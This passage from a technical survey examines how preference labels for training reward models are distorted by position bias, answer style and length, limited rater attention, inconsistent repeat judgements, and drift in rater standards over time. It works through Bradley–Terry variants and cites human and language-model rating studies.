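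A model like this would have little to learn from ordinary preference data. With only two answers on screen, the log odds are

$$v_A(\varnothing)-v_B(\varnothing)+v_A(\{B\})-v_B(\{A\})$$

This expression can take any value for each pair, so without further restrictions the model becomes the pair model of the previous section, which allows cycles. Pairwise comparisons alone can't separate an answer's basic score from the effect of its rival. They also can't show how adding a third answer would change raters' choices. To learn that, developers would have to show raters the same answers in lists of different lengths.

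With such data, one would also have to choose which score to use as the reward. The basic score $v_A(\varnothing)$ seems the natural choice, since users normally receive a single answer and this score leaves out the influence of decoys and duplicates. But raters always choose from lists, so its value depends on the model's assumptions about an answer shown alone.

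## Order, style and limited attention within one comparison

When a rater compares two answers, the choice can depend on the order in which the rater reads them, their length and layout, and how much effort it takes to find their flaws. Swapping the answers reveals an order effect, which one extra parameter in the Bradley–Terry model can capture. A preference for style or a lack of attention may be undetectable in the votes.

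### Adding order to the formula

Davidson and Beaver extended the Bradley–Terry model in 1977 to allow for the order of the two items. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, apply the extension to language-model raters, using a position term $b$:

$$\text{log odds of A over B}=\begin{cases}s_A-s_B+b & \text{if A comes first}\\ s_A-s_B-b & \text{if A comes second}\end{cases}$$

A positive $b$ favours the first answer, and a negative $b$ favours the second. If A leads B by 1 and $b$ is 0.3, raters choose A 78.6% of the time when it comes first and 66.8% when it comes second.

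Randomising sides removes any average advantage from position. A then comes first half the time and wins 72.7% of comparisons overall, close to the 73.1% it would win without an order effect. Two equally good answers each win half the time, because the average of $\sigma(b)$ and $\sigma(-b)$ is one half. A better answer always wins more than half the time, because its lead raises both terms of that average.

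Averaging the two orders doesn't remove every effect of order, because it also shrinks the gap between answers. With $b=0.3$, a true gap of 1 becomes 0.98, which is a negligible change. With $b=2$ and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the neighbouring answers appear 0.45 apart and the outer two 1.05 apart. The two smaller gaps add up to 0.90 rather than 1.05, so the averaged choices fail the cycle-sum condition even though the rater has one fixed score for every answer. Cai and colleagues therefore estimate $b$ and remove it instead of averaging the two orders.

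The simplest way to estimate $b$ is to show a pair in both orders, since the log odds that a given answer wins differ by $2b$ between them. A loop also works: if A comes before B, B before C, and C before A, the scores cancel and the log odds that the first answer wins add up to $3b$. But if a developer only compares new models with old ones and always puts the new model's answer first, no amount of data can distinguish an order effect of $b$ from new models being better by $b$.

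### Position effects in human raters

For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Wang, Bukharin and colleagues had three to five people judge each pair of answers. The second answer won in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, with no overall preference in the rest. Much of the difference came from "slightly better" verdicts, which favored the second answer in 18.5% of tasks and the first in 14.8%. If order caused the whole difference, the position term would be about −0.13.

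But order may not be the cause. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second answers. The raters also scored each answer separately for helpfulness, and the second scored higher in 39.3% of tasks, against 33.9% for the first. These scores are consistent with the second answers being better, though reading order could have influenced them too.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 decisive votes from Compar:IA, a comparison website run by the French government, and found that the model labelled A won 49.94% of them. But they describe the dataset as balanced by construction, so the figure may be weak evidence about the voters. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, report a human rate of almost exactly 50%, but they assigned the sides at random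 after people had voted. The human position effect on written answers is probably small, but none of these datasets measures it cleanly.

### Position effects in language-model raters

The evidence on order effects is much better for language models, because researchers can easily ask a model about the same pair in both orders. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models on MT-Bench, a set of answers with human verdicts. The share of verdicts for one position differed from one half by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Larger and newer models tended to do better, but the difference was 12.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is from the same family as the best model.

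The direction of the order effect also varies. The raters in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) favoured the first answer on average. Wedgwood and colleagues presented 27,734 pairs in random order, and all three models they tested favoured the second answer. GPT-5.1 chose it 53.1% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 52.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 61.2%.

Position effects vary across tasks even within a single model. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4.1 points from one half in Norman and colleagues' test. But *BayesJudge* (2026) lists 908 pairs of summaries where order affected the same model's verdict. The model chose the summary shown second in 794 of them and the first in only one. An estimate of $b$ from one kind of text may therefore be of little use for another.

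Order effects can be large enough to outweigh the content. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, used Llama 3.1 70B to compare summaries that people had already judged. Its choice matched the human verdict 93.8% of the time when the preferred summary came second, but only 27.5% of the time when it came first. If every pair had the same quality gap, these figures would imply a gap of 0.87 and a position term of −1.84 for the summary shown first. Without the order effect, Llama's choices would match the human verdicts about 71% of the time. Averaging the two orders gives only 61%, an example of the shrinkage described above.

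A rater with no average preference for either position can still be sensitive to order, if it favours the first answer on some pairs and the second on others. *PRIMEAPE*'s raters kept their verdict in only 64.8% of comparisons when the answers were swapped, and the paper warns that a low average effect doesn't mean verdicts stay the same after a swap. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), order decided between 8% and 84% of items across runs, with a median of 40%. A single position term can't describe a rater whose order effect changes direction from pair to pair.

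Order matters most when the answers are close in quality. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found this for GPT-4, whose position effect almost disappeared when the two models differed greatly in performance. *AudioJudge* (2025) found the same pattern for speech clips. A constant position term predicts this pattern. With $b=0.5$, swapping two equally good answers changes the probability of choosing A by 24 percentage points, but if A's score is 3 higher, the change is only 5 points. Randomizing the order therefore matters most for the close pairs that developers often want raters to settle.

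### Length and formatting

Arena-style leaderboards can allow for style by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$\text{log odds of A over B}=s_A-s_B+\sum_f\gamma_f z_f$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the scores of the two language models. For each feature $f$, such as length or the number of headings, $z_f$ measures how much more of it A's answer has than B's. The fit estimates the coefficients $\gamma_f$ together with the scores. A model's adjusted score then describes how it would do against a rival whose answers had the same measured style.

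Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this method in *RSI Arena* on votes about ten language models that AI agents had trained. For each feature, they divided the difference between the two answers by their total, so answers of 300 and 100 words get the same value as answers of 3,000 and 1,000. They rescaled the values to have a standard deviation of 1. The table shows their coefficients for two rounds of voting, with 95% intervals, alongside those that Chatbot Arena's operators published in 2024.

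| Feature | First round (795 votes) | Second round (1,096 votes) | Chatbot Arena, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.17 (−0.04 to 0.37) | 0.39 (0.24 to 0.56) | 0.25 |
| List items | 0.29 (0.12 to 0.49) | 0.22 (0.07 to 0.37) | 0.03 |
| Headings | −0.01 (−0.19 to 0.17) | 0.12 (−0.02 to 0.25) | 0.02 |
| Bold text | 0.22 (0.03 to 0.45) | −0.01 (−0.16 to 0.16) | 0.02 |

A coefficient of 0.39 means that, between two equally rated models, an answer one standard deviation longer wins about 60% of the time if the other features match. The coefficients for bold text and headings changed a good deal between rounds. The samples are small, and long answers tend to contain more lists, headings and bold text, so it is hard to tell from the fit which feature voters responded to.

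The much larger French dataset has the same problem. When Zilinskas and colleagues included bold text as the only style feature, a one-standard-deviation increase in bold text was associated with 27.0% higher odds of winning. This fell to 19.0% when they added the other formatting features, and to 11.0% when they also added length and language features and used the slightly smaller set of votes that had every measurement. In that last fit, the coefficient for length corresponded to 8.3% higher odds, and the coefficient for vocabulary variety to 16.8%.

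These effects are small for a single vote. An 11% increase in the odds raises a 50% chance of winning to 52.6%. But the effects matter a lot for the leaderboard, where the full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places.

It is less clear that the adjusted ranking is better. A longer answer may be more complete, and a list may make instructions easier to follow, so adjusting for style can also remove real differences in quality. Zilinskas and colleagues compared both rankings with outside benchmarks and found no sign that the adjusted one measured capability better. They recommend publishing the two side by side.

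Results from one model in *RSI Arena* show how hard it is to separate length from quality. After the agent that trained it saw visitors' votes, the model's median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens (words or pieces of words). Its rating gap to a reference model narrowed from 207 points to 35, even after Huang, Wang and colleagues adjusted both ratings for length and formatting. The longer answers probably contained more of what visitors wanted, but the adjustment may also have been too small for such a large change.

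Language-model raters don't all share this preference for length. In Norman and colleagues' test, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 models. But Wedgwood and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 favoured longer and more formal answers to questions about academic life from Reddit, while people tended to prefer concise, informal ones. A reward model trained on GPT-5.1's labels would therefore learn different preferences from one trained on human labels.

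### Why a taste for style fits the model perfectly

Suppose each answer has a true quality $R$, and raters also give it a bonus $t$ for style. The log odds are then

$$(R_A-R_B)+(t_A-t_B)=(R_A+t_A)-(R_B+t_B)$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary Bradley–Terry model in which each answer's score is its quality plus its bonus. Xing points out that a reward equal to this sum can represent the choices exactly and still rank answers in the wrong order. For example, if a plain, accurate answer has quality 1 and no bonus, and a well-formatted but mistaken one has quality 0 and a bonus of 1.5, raters choose the mistaken answer 62% of the time and the reward model learns to score it 0.5 higher.

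No test of fit can reveal a bonus for style, because the Bradley–Terry model still fits the votes. The log odds add up to zero around every loop of comparisons, and more votes only make the estimate of quality plus bonus more precise. Swapping the order of the answers doesn't help either, since each answer keeps its style.

Style terms use extra information, the measured features of each answer, to estimate how much of a score is associated with length or bold text, but a person still has to decide whether that part counts as quality. They also miss features nobody measured, such as a confident tone. To find out whether raters respond to style itself, researchers need to change an answer's style while keeping its content the same.

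### The attention model

Even a rater who doesn't care about style may judge by it, because it is quick to see. Checking a citation or running a piece of code takes much longer. Xing's attention model describes what this does to the labels:

$$\text{log odds of A over B}=h+m\,\Delta$$

$\Delta$ is the true quality gap between A and B, as the rater would judge it after considering everything relevant. The non-negative attention multiplier $m$ scales the gap's effect on the choice. The default term $h$ covers anything that favors A or B regardless of quality, including order, a familiar format or a prior expectation. Both $h$ and $m$ can differ from pair to pair.

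The formula comes from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of a better decision against the cost of gathering information. Suppose information costs the rater $\kappa$ per unit, and let $\bar p_A$ and $\bar p_B$ be the probabilities of choosing each answer, averaged over everything the evidence might show. The rater's best strategy then gives log odds of

$$\log\frac{\bar p_A}{\bar p_B}+\frac{\Delta}{\kappa}$$

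once the evidence is fixed. The logarithm is the default term, and the attention multiplier is $1/\kappa$, so a flaw that is costly to check has little effect on the choice. Xing uses the theory as motivation and doesn't claim that raters solve this problem exactly. In practice, $m$ also absorbs differences in effort and skill.

If $h$ is zero and $m$ is the same for every pair, limited attention shrinks every gap by the same factor, so the ranking is unchanged and Bradley–Terry still fits. If $m$ varies between pairs, the log odds generally no longer sum to zero around loops, which is one possible explanation for the misfit in the Arena votes. Uneven attention can also make the fitted scores rank two answers in the wrong order, as a later section shows.

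### Close pairs and hidden flaws

A vote near 50–50 can mean two very different things. The answers may be almost equally good, or one may have a serious flaw that most raters overlook. Take a close pair with a true gap of 0.2 that raters examine fully, and a pair with a true gap of 4 where the flaw is so hard to find that $m$ is only 0.05. With no default term, the log odds are

$$\text{close pair:}\quad 1\times 0.2=0.2$$
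$$\text{hidden flaw:}\quad 0.05\times 4=0.2$$

Raters choose the better answer 55% of the time in both pairs, so Bradley–Terry gives both a reward gap of 0.2. With full attention, they would still choose the better answer 55% of the time in the close pair, but 98% of the time in the pair with the hidden flaw.

Collecting more votes can't separate the two cases, because votes reveal only the product of attention and quality. Doubling $\Delta$ and halving $m$ leaves every probability unchanged. With a default term, even the direction of the gap is uncertain. If B is better by 1 and raters examine the pair fully, a default of 1.2 in favour of A again gives log odds of 0.2. Xing proves more generally that, for any proposed set of true rewards, some choice of default terms reproduces all the observed probabilities exactly. Training a larger reward model on the same votes doesn't solve this problem.

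The result depends on leaving $h$ and $m$ free for every pair. Assuming that they are constant, or depend on measured features in a known way, can make the true gap recoverable up to scale, but the votes alone can't confirm either assumption.

Low attention also makes labels much less informative. Suppose a developer knows that there is no default term and that the gap is either 4 or −4, and wants to find out which with at most a 5% chance of error. One label is enough when $m=1$, but Xing's lower bound is 82 labels when $m=0.05$. Halving $m$ from there roughly quadruples this bound.

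When raters split over a pair because of a hidden flaw, more labels of the same kind add very little. This weakens a common reason for collecting more labels on such pairs. Under Bradley–Terry, a label carries the most information about the gap when the vote is evenly split. Giving raters more time or a fact-checking tool would help more, provided it raises $m$.

### What response times and gaze add

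Response times might measure the gap separately from the choice. Xing tested this on data from a perception study by Tavares and colleagues, not on ratings of written answers. In 31,854 trials, 25 people saw two tilted bars and chose the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true gap, which ranged from −3 to 3.

Sensitivity varied sixfold between people. When Xing fitted a logistic curve to each person's choices, the slope ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. At a gap of 1, the least sensitive person would choose correctly 61% of the time and the most sensitive 94%. If raters of text differ this much and judge different pairs, $m$ will vary between pairs even if each rater is consistent.

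A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer to the target but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the gap, which is more but still little for one trial. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest.

Gaze behaved like a default term. At a given gap, looking at one bar for a second longer than the other was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log odds of choosing it, nearly as much as one step in the true gap. The direction of causation is unclear, since people may look longer at a bar they are already leaning towards.

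These results make response times worth recording, but they don't show that timing can reveal a hidden flaw. The difference between the bars was visible, and people decided faster when it was larger. A rater who never notices a false citation may take as long as if the two answers were equally good, or may decide quickly based on style. Reading time also grows with the length of the answers. A direct test would be to plant known errors in written answers and check whether raters who missed them took a different amount of time from raters comparing answers of equal quality.

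## Whether a rater gives the same answer twice

Showing the same pair to the same rater twice is the simplest way to measure how much of the noise in preference data comes from within one person. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't require the two verdicts to match. It treats every judgement as a fresh draw, so a rater who prefers A with probability $p$ chooses the same answer both times with probability

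$$p^2+(1-p)^2$$

If $p$ is 0.6, the chance that the rater gives the same answer twice is 0.36 + 0.16, or 52%, barely better than chance. If $p$ is 0.9, it is 82%. Some reversals are therefore normal, and most should occur on close pairs.

Repeats also help to explain why raters disagree with one another. Suppose 60% of votes favour A over B. Every rater might lean slightly towards A, or 60% of raters might always choose A while the rest always choose B. Bradley–Terry gives a score gap of 0.41 either way, and two different raters agree 52% of the time either way. But raters who only lean towards A repeat their own verdict 52% of the time, while raters with settled views always repeat it. In general, if rater $i$ prefers A with probability $p_i$,

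$$\text{agreement with oneself}-\text{agreement with others}=2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$$

Since a variance can't be negative, raters should agree with themselves at least as often as with each other. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so on a retest they should have repeated their own answers at least that often, provided their preferences hadn't changed.

Repeat agreement is a poor way to detect weak preferences. A rater with no preference repeats a verdict 50% of the time, and one who chooses a particular option 60% of the time repeats a verdict 52% of the time. Telling these rates apart takes about 2,500 repeated comparisons. Memory can also inflate agreement, because a rater who recognises a pair may repeat the earlier answer.

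### The same answers three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) reports a small test of this kind on language-model answers. Participants supplied their own ChatGPT queries and compared two answers from the same model, one written with access to facts about them and one without. A language model had screened the pairs for substantial differences. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of their comparisons again, without seeing their earlier choices.

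Participants chose the same side both times on 51 of 75 pairs (68.0%). Agreement was 73.9% on pairs where they had first called one answer "much better" (34 of 46) and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better" (17 of 29). Bradley–Terry predicts more agreement when the preference is stronger, but with so few comparisons the difference could be chance. Participants could also answer "about the same", as they did for 18% of the judgements in the main dataset, so some of the 24 mismatches may be ties.

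Bradley–Terry is consistent with raters repeating their answer 68% of the time. We would expect this rate if raters favoured one answer with probability 0.8 in every pair, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.39.

The researchers dropped the "slightly better" labels and built a reward model that predicted 72.8% of the remaining choices, which they describe as approaching the 73.9% retest rate. But a model's accuracy can exceed the retest rate. If raters favour one answer with probability 0.85 in every pair, they agree with themselves about 74% of the time, but a model that always picks the favoured answer is right 85% of the time. Accuracy is limited to 74% only if raters are certain about some pairs and choose at random on the others.

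### Where repeat answers are more stable

People can be much more consistent than this when a choice is easy. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked 82 people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The same six pairs of patients appeared twice in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. People gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time on the three pairs where almost everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time on the three contested pairs.

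These percentages are higher than the corresponding rates of repeat agreement. A rater who gives their usual answer 86% of the time gives the same answer on two occasions about 76% of the time.

Votes on one contested pair of patients split 53 to 47, and most of the split came from people with different but fairly settled views. The average person gave their usual answer 86% of the time. Bradley–Terry, fitted to the pooled votes, would put the two patients 0.12 apart and predict that people repeat their choice about half the time.

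Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, they departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, which corresponds to repeat agreement of roughly 89% to 68%. The least stable kidney decision was therefore about as unstable as the comparisons of ChatGPT answers. The 404 may be unusually careful, since another 823 people passed the attention checks but completed fewer sessions.

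Keswani and colleagues also fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's other choices and used it to estimate the gap between the two options in each repeated pair. People were less consistent when the gap was smaller, as the model predicts. But decision rules fitted to different sessions agreed less as the time between sessions grew. Independent noise in each judgement can't produce that pattern, so some people were changing how they decided, even though the study lasted no more than two weeks.

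The response scale also matters. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to rate how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. Each person saw three pairs again, at least 12 items later and with the sides reversed. Across the 24 repeats, raters gave exactly the same score 16 times for overall similarity, 18 times for form and 19 times for meaning. Every repeat score was within one point of the original.

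An exact match rate of 67% to 79% is similar to the memory study's result, but the errors are much less serious. A change from 3 to 4 is a small error in a similarity rating, whereas an equally small change of impression can reverse a choice between two close answers. The raters also had less time to forget, and similarity is probably easier to judge consistently than preference.

Aggregated scores can be more stable still. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), the language model Gemma 4 31B scored the quality of discussion messages in three separate runs. The reliability coefficient, which is 1 when all runs agree perfectly, was 0.93 for scores aggregated by person and 0.95 by group. Averaging over messages removes much of the noise in individual judgements, so these figures don't show how often Gemma would reverse a single pairwise choice.

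Some apparent inconsistency comes from the texts being compared rather than from the rater. In *Compare without Despair*, Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta (2024) showed raters five different pairs of summaries of each news article, all from the same two language models. Raters picked the same model only 46% of the time. They could have judged every pair reliably and still switched models, because the quality of each model's summaries varied. Raters were more consistent when the two models' summaries were easier to tell apart.

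### Different scores for the same content

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many labels used in RLHF don't express a preference. They searched two public datasets for people who had scored similar content more than once. In PRISM, people scored answers from language models on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored prompts from 0 to 100 for harm.

On PRISM, the two scores differed by 15 points or more in 136 of 683 similar pairs scored by the same person (19.9%). On PluriHarms, they did so in 240 of 673 pairs (35.7%).

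The PRISM figure is a poor measure of inconsistency. Of the 136 pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical answers, and a rater should often score different answers differently. The rate is also uncertain, because a robustness check in the same paper counts 43,933 similar pairs at the same similarity threshold, 54.9% of them inconsistent. The paper doesn't explain why the numbers are so different.

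In 44 of the 136 pairs, the prompt, answer and model were the same, yet the two scores differed by 35 points on average and by as much as 90. Ghafouri and colleagues selected these pairs for differing by at least 15 points, so they show that large contradictions happen, but not how often. The rest of the conversation could also differ within a pair, so a person who scores "You're welcome!" at 100 once and 50 another time may be reacting to the advice that came before it.

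### From no attitude to genuine preference

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases into four categories, each of which they think developers should handle differently.

| Category | Cases | Example | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 | Drop the label or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
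| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

The idea of a missing attitude comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions were nearly unrelated to their earlier answers. Many apparently had no opinion but answered anyway. In 1995, the psychologist Paul Slovic described how people often construct a preference only when asked, using whichever considerations come to mind. A rater who does this can find a neutral reply about Kanye West balanced on one day and evasive on another.

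The two kinds of answer distort a Bradley–Terry score differently. Suppose 30% of raters have no attitude and choose at random, while the rest prefer A 90% of the time. A then wins 78% of comparisons, and the fitted score gap shrinks from 2.20 to 1.27.

When a rater constructs a preference while answering, the reward gap between two answers may not describe any state the rater is in. Suppose a rater chooses a neutral answer over a blunt one 90% of the time when thinking about fairness, but 30% of the time when thinking about usefulness. If the two considerations are equally likely to come to mind in each comparison, the rater chooses the neutral answer 60% of the time and repeats a verdict 52% of the time. Telling the rater to judge fairness would raise repeat agreement to 82%, and telling the rater to judge usefulness would raise it to 58%.

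The categories are easier to define than to apply. Ghafouri and colleagues assigned them partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that they classed all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar exchanges as missing attitudes. They acknowledge that a missing attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look the same in the data.

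Consistent answers can also measure the wrong thing. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each could give the same verdict every time, so repeating the question wouldn't reveal that they interpret it differently.

### Rewording the same request

PluriHarms raters never scored exactly the same prompt twice, but seven pairs were similar enough to compare. One researcher judged three of these pairs to be the same request in different words. In those three, 16.7% of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points between the two wordings, though the rate varied a great deal.

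| Request | Average harm scores for the two wordings | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

One person scored the reactor request 100 in one wording and 0 in the other. Ghafouri and colleagues treat such differences as evidence of constructed preferences, but without exact repeats we can't know how much the scores would have changed under the same wording. For the app request, the individual differences nearly averaged out, as ordinary noise would. Only the reactor scores shifted clearly in one direction, and the two reactor wordings may not be fully equivalent, since the lower-scored one is a request for ways to maximise power output.

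In the other four pairs, one prompt was meant to be more harmful than the other, and 7.9% of ratings reversed that order by more than 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people using two reworded harm prompts, and one of the rewordings changed the average score significantly.

These were absolute ratings of prompts, so they don't directly measure how often rewording reverses a choice between two answers. Rewording could reverse a choice if, for example, more alarming wording made a refusal look better than a helpful answer.

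### Whether inconsistent raters change the harm label

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked what would happen if developers removed the least consistent PluriHarms raters. They measured inconsistency by dividing how much a person's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, by how much they would vary across a random set of prompts that person had scored. The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65.

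According to the main text, filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped the majority label between harmful and harmless on 18.6% of prompts. In the appendix's simulation with panels of five raters, 17 prompts changed label when the panels contained only consistent raters and 11 when they contained only inconsistent ones. The appendix doesn't show how these counts produce 18.6%. The 28 changes together would be 18.6% of about 150 prompts, so that figure may combine the two comparisons. Some labels decided by close votes would also flip if developers removed half the raters at random, and the paper doesn't report how often this happens.

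The measure is a bigger problem, because it doesn't use repeated judgements. Suppose one rater scores a mild question about weapons at 10 and a request for a bomb design at 90, while another scores both at 90. The measure tends to count the second rater as more consistent, although the first may just be distinguishing between mild and serious requests. The second rater also gives higher harm scores, so part of the link between consistency and severity may come from the measure itself.

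### Could a richer noise model absorb the inconsistency?

One objection to the four categories is that statisticians can already model unreliable raters. One extension of Bradley–Terry gives each rater a sensitivity that multiplies every score gap, much like the attention multiplier in Xing's model. A rater who answers at random has a sensitivity of zero. Other extensions allow some items to be noisier than others.

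Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist but give two reasons why they aren't enough. One is that the inconsistency leans towards lenient harm judgements, whereas standard noise has no direction. Even if that lean is real, a model can represent it by adding a constant to all of a rater's scores, and the constant cancels in a pairwise comparison. A rater who scores everything 13 points lower may call a harmful prompt harmless but will still rank two prompts in the same order. The lean is therefore a problem for absolute labels, but it affects Bradley–Terry only if raters are more lenient towards some answers than others.

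Their other, stronger reason is that a missing attitude, a preference that depends on wording and a misunderstood task need different remedies, and extra noise parameters don't necessarily distinguish them. For example, a rater whose settled views are unrelated to the majority's can get a fitted sensitivity near zero, just like a rater who answers at random. Repeating some pairs would distinguish these two raters, since the one with settled views would give the same answers again.

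Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. They estimate that this would add 5% to 10% to the cost of labelling. But with 20 repeats, the standard error of one rater's agreement rate is about 11 percentage points, so a rater who chose at random would be hard to distinguish from one with the 68% rate in the memory study. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters based on these repeats would produce a better reward model.

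## How raters' standards change over months

Over the months or years it can take to collect a preference dataset, raters may become stricter, start to care about different qualities, or leave and be replaced. Unlike the changes in verdict from one showing to the next described in the previous section, which can go either way, rater drift is a lasting change in one direction, so collecting more labels doesn't average it away. The best-documented kind of drift, a rise in strictness, mostly cancels out when raters compare two answers.

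### Three kinds of drift

Raters can become more or less severe, which changes how good any answer must be to earn a given mark. They can also change how much weight they give each attribute, as when they come to care less about accuracy and more about warmth. A change in who is rating can cause either shift, even if no individual rater's standards change.

New raters can also be less careful than earlier ones. *What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024), a study of paraphrases in news interviews, reports that crowdworkers who joined later passed fewer quality checks and took longer. The researchers couldn't explain the difference, and they recruited everyone at once in later studies.

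Exam boards have long measured markers' severity, because a pupil's grade shouldn't depend on who marked that year. In 2000, Congdon and McQueen published a study of how stable severity is in large testing programmes. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* followed the markers of a national English writing exam from 2002 to 2014. Individual markers' severity and consistency changed over time, which made it difficult to predict one year's marking from the last. Past records became less useful as the group's membership changed.

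Drift in marking can still have little effect on pupils' scores. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* found that marking stayed stable in mathematics and became slightly harsher on short English answers. Essay marking became slightly harsher on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The accumulated drift changed pupils' final scores by less than one point, on scales with ranges of 432 to 582 points.

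### What cancels in a comparison

Suppose a rater's score for answer A at time $t$ adds up its qualities $q_{A,k}$, each multiplied by a weight $w_k(t)$, and subtracts a severity term $c(t)$:

$$s_A(t)=\sum_k w_k(t)\,q_{A,k}-c(t)$$

Under Bradley–Terry, the log odds that A beats B are then

$$s_A(t)-s_B(t)=\sum_k w_k(t)\,(q_{A,k}-q_{B,k})$$

The severity term appears in both scores, so it cancels, however much it changes over time. Whitehouse and Pollitt make the same argument about exams in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement*. A judge's leniency or severity affects the marks they give but not which of two scripts they judge to be better.

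Labels on single answers don't have this protection. Suppose a rater accepts an answer with probability $\sigma(s-r)$, where $s$ is the answer's score and $r$ is the rater's acceptance threshold. The rater accepts an answer 1 point above the threshold 73% of the time. If the threshold rises by 1 point, the rater accepts the same answer 50% of the time.

The weights don't cancel. Suppose A exceeds B by 2 on accuracy and trails it by 1 on warmth:

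| Period | Weights on accuracy and warmth | Log odds of A over B | Probability that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 and 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0.731 |
| Second | 0.4 and 1.2 | 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4 | 0.401 |
| Both, in equal numbers | – | 0.27 | 0.566 |

The pooled figure of 0.566 doesn't match the preference rate in either period. A reward model fitted to all the labels scores A 0.27 above B, although current raters prefer B. With $\beta=0.1$, the next training stage would multiply the odds of writing A over B by about 14, whereas using current raters' labels alone would divide those odds by about 55.

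The cycle-sum test would probably miss this. If a third answer, C, matches B on accuracy and A on warmth, the three answers have exact Bradley–Terry scores within each period. But pooling the periods gives log odds of 0.27 for A over B, 1.10 for B over C and −1.30 for C over A. These sum to only 0.07, and putting that sum two standard errors from zero would take about 14,000 votes on each pair.

Becoming stricter is a severity shift in this sense only if the extra deduction falls equally on both answers and so cancels. A rater who starts to deduct more for every factual error has changed a weight instead, because one answer may contain more errors than the other. *Modelling and Analysis of Temporal Preference Drifts* (2018) similarly models changes in a user's general bias separately from changes in the features the user prefers, for recommender systems.

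### Arena votes on unchanged models

The strongest evidence on severity comes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors judged the same unchanged models for months without knowing which ones they were reading. Chen and colleagues analysed 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of these models, cast between 1 May 2023 and 14 August 2024. They counted a model as unchanged if its vendor had published it as a fixed version or its weights were public and fixed, and they excluded names that could point to a newer model.

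The regression compares votes on a pair only with other votes on the same pair, so the arrival of new models can't by itself create a trend. The table shows the monthly change in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Outcome | Whole period | January to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| "Both are bad" | +1.71 (0.18) | +1.91 (0.23) |
| One answer wins | −1.62 (0.14) | −1.96 (0.16) |
| Tie | −0.09 (0.22) | +0.05 (0.29) |
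| Stronger model's share of decisive votes | +0.13 (0.13) | 0.00 (0.13) |

"Both are bad" made up 17.1% of all these votes, so a rise of 1.71 percentage points a month is large. The regression estimates that by August 2024 the share was 17.8 points higher than in May 2023 for the same pairs. This estimate combines short, overlapping records from many pairs, because visitors cast 92% of the votes in 2024 and the median vote was on a pair that visitors judged over only 2.1 months. Among the few pairs with votes spread over at least six months, the share rose more slowly, by 1.10 points a month.

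A simpler check uses the 14 pairs with at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in all 14 pairs, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The average early vote and the average late vote were about five months apart.

Over seven months of 2024, visitors who chose a winner picked the stronger model about two thirds of the time. That rate showed no trend (the 95% interval for its change is −1.9 to 1.9 percentage points), while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points.

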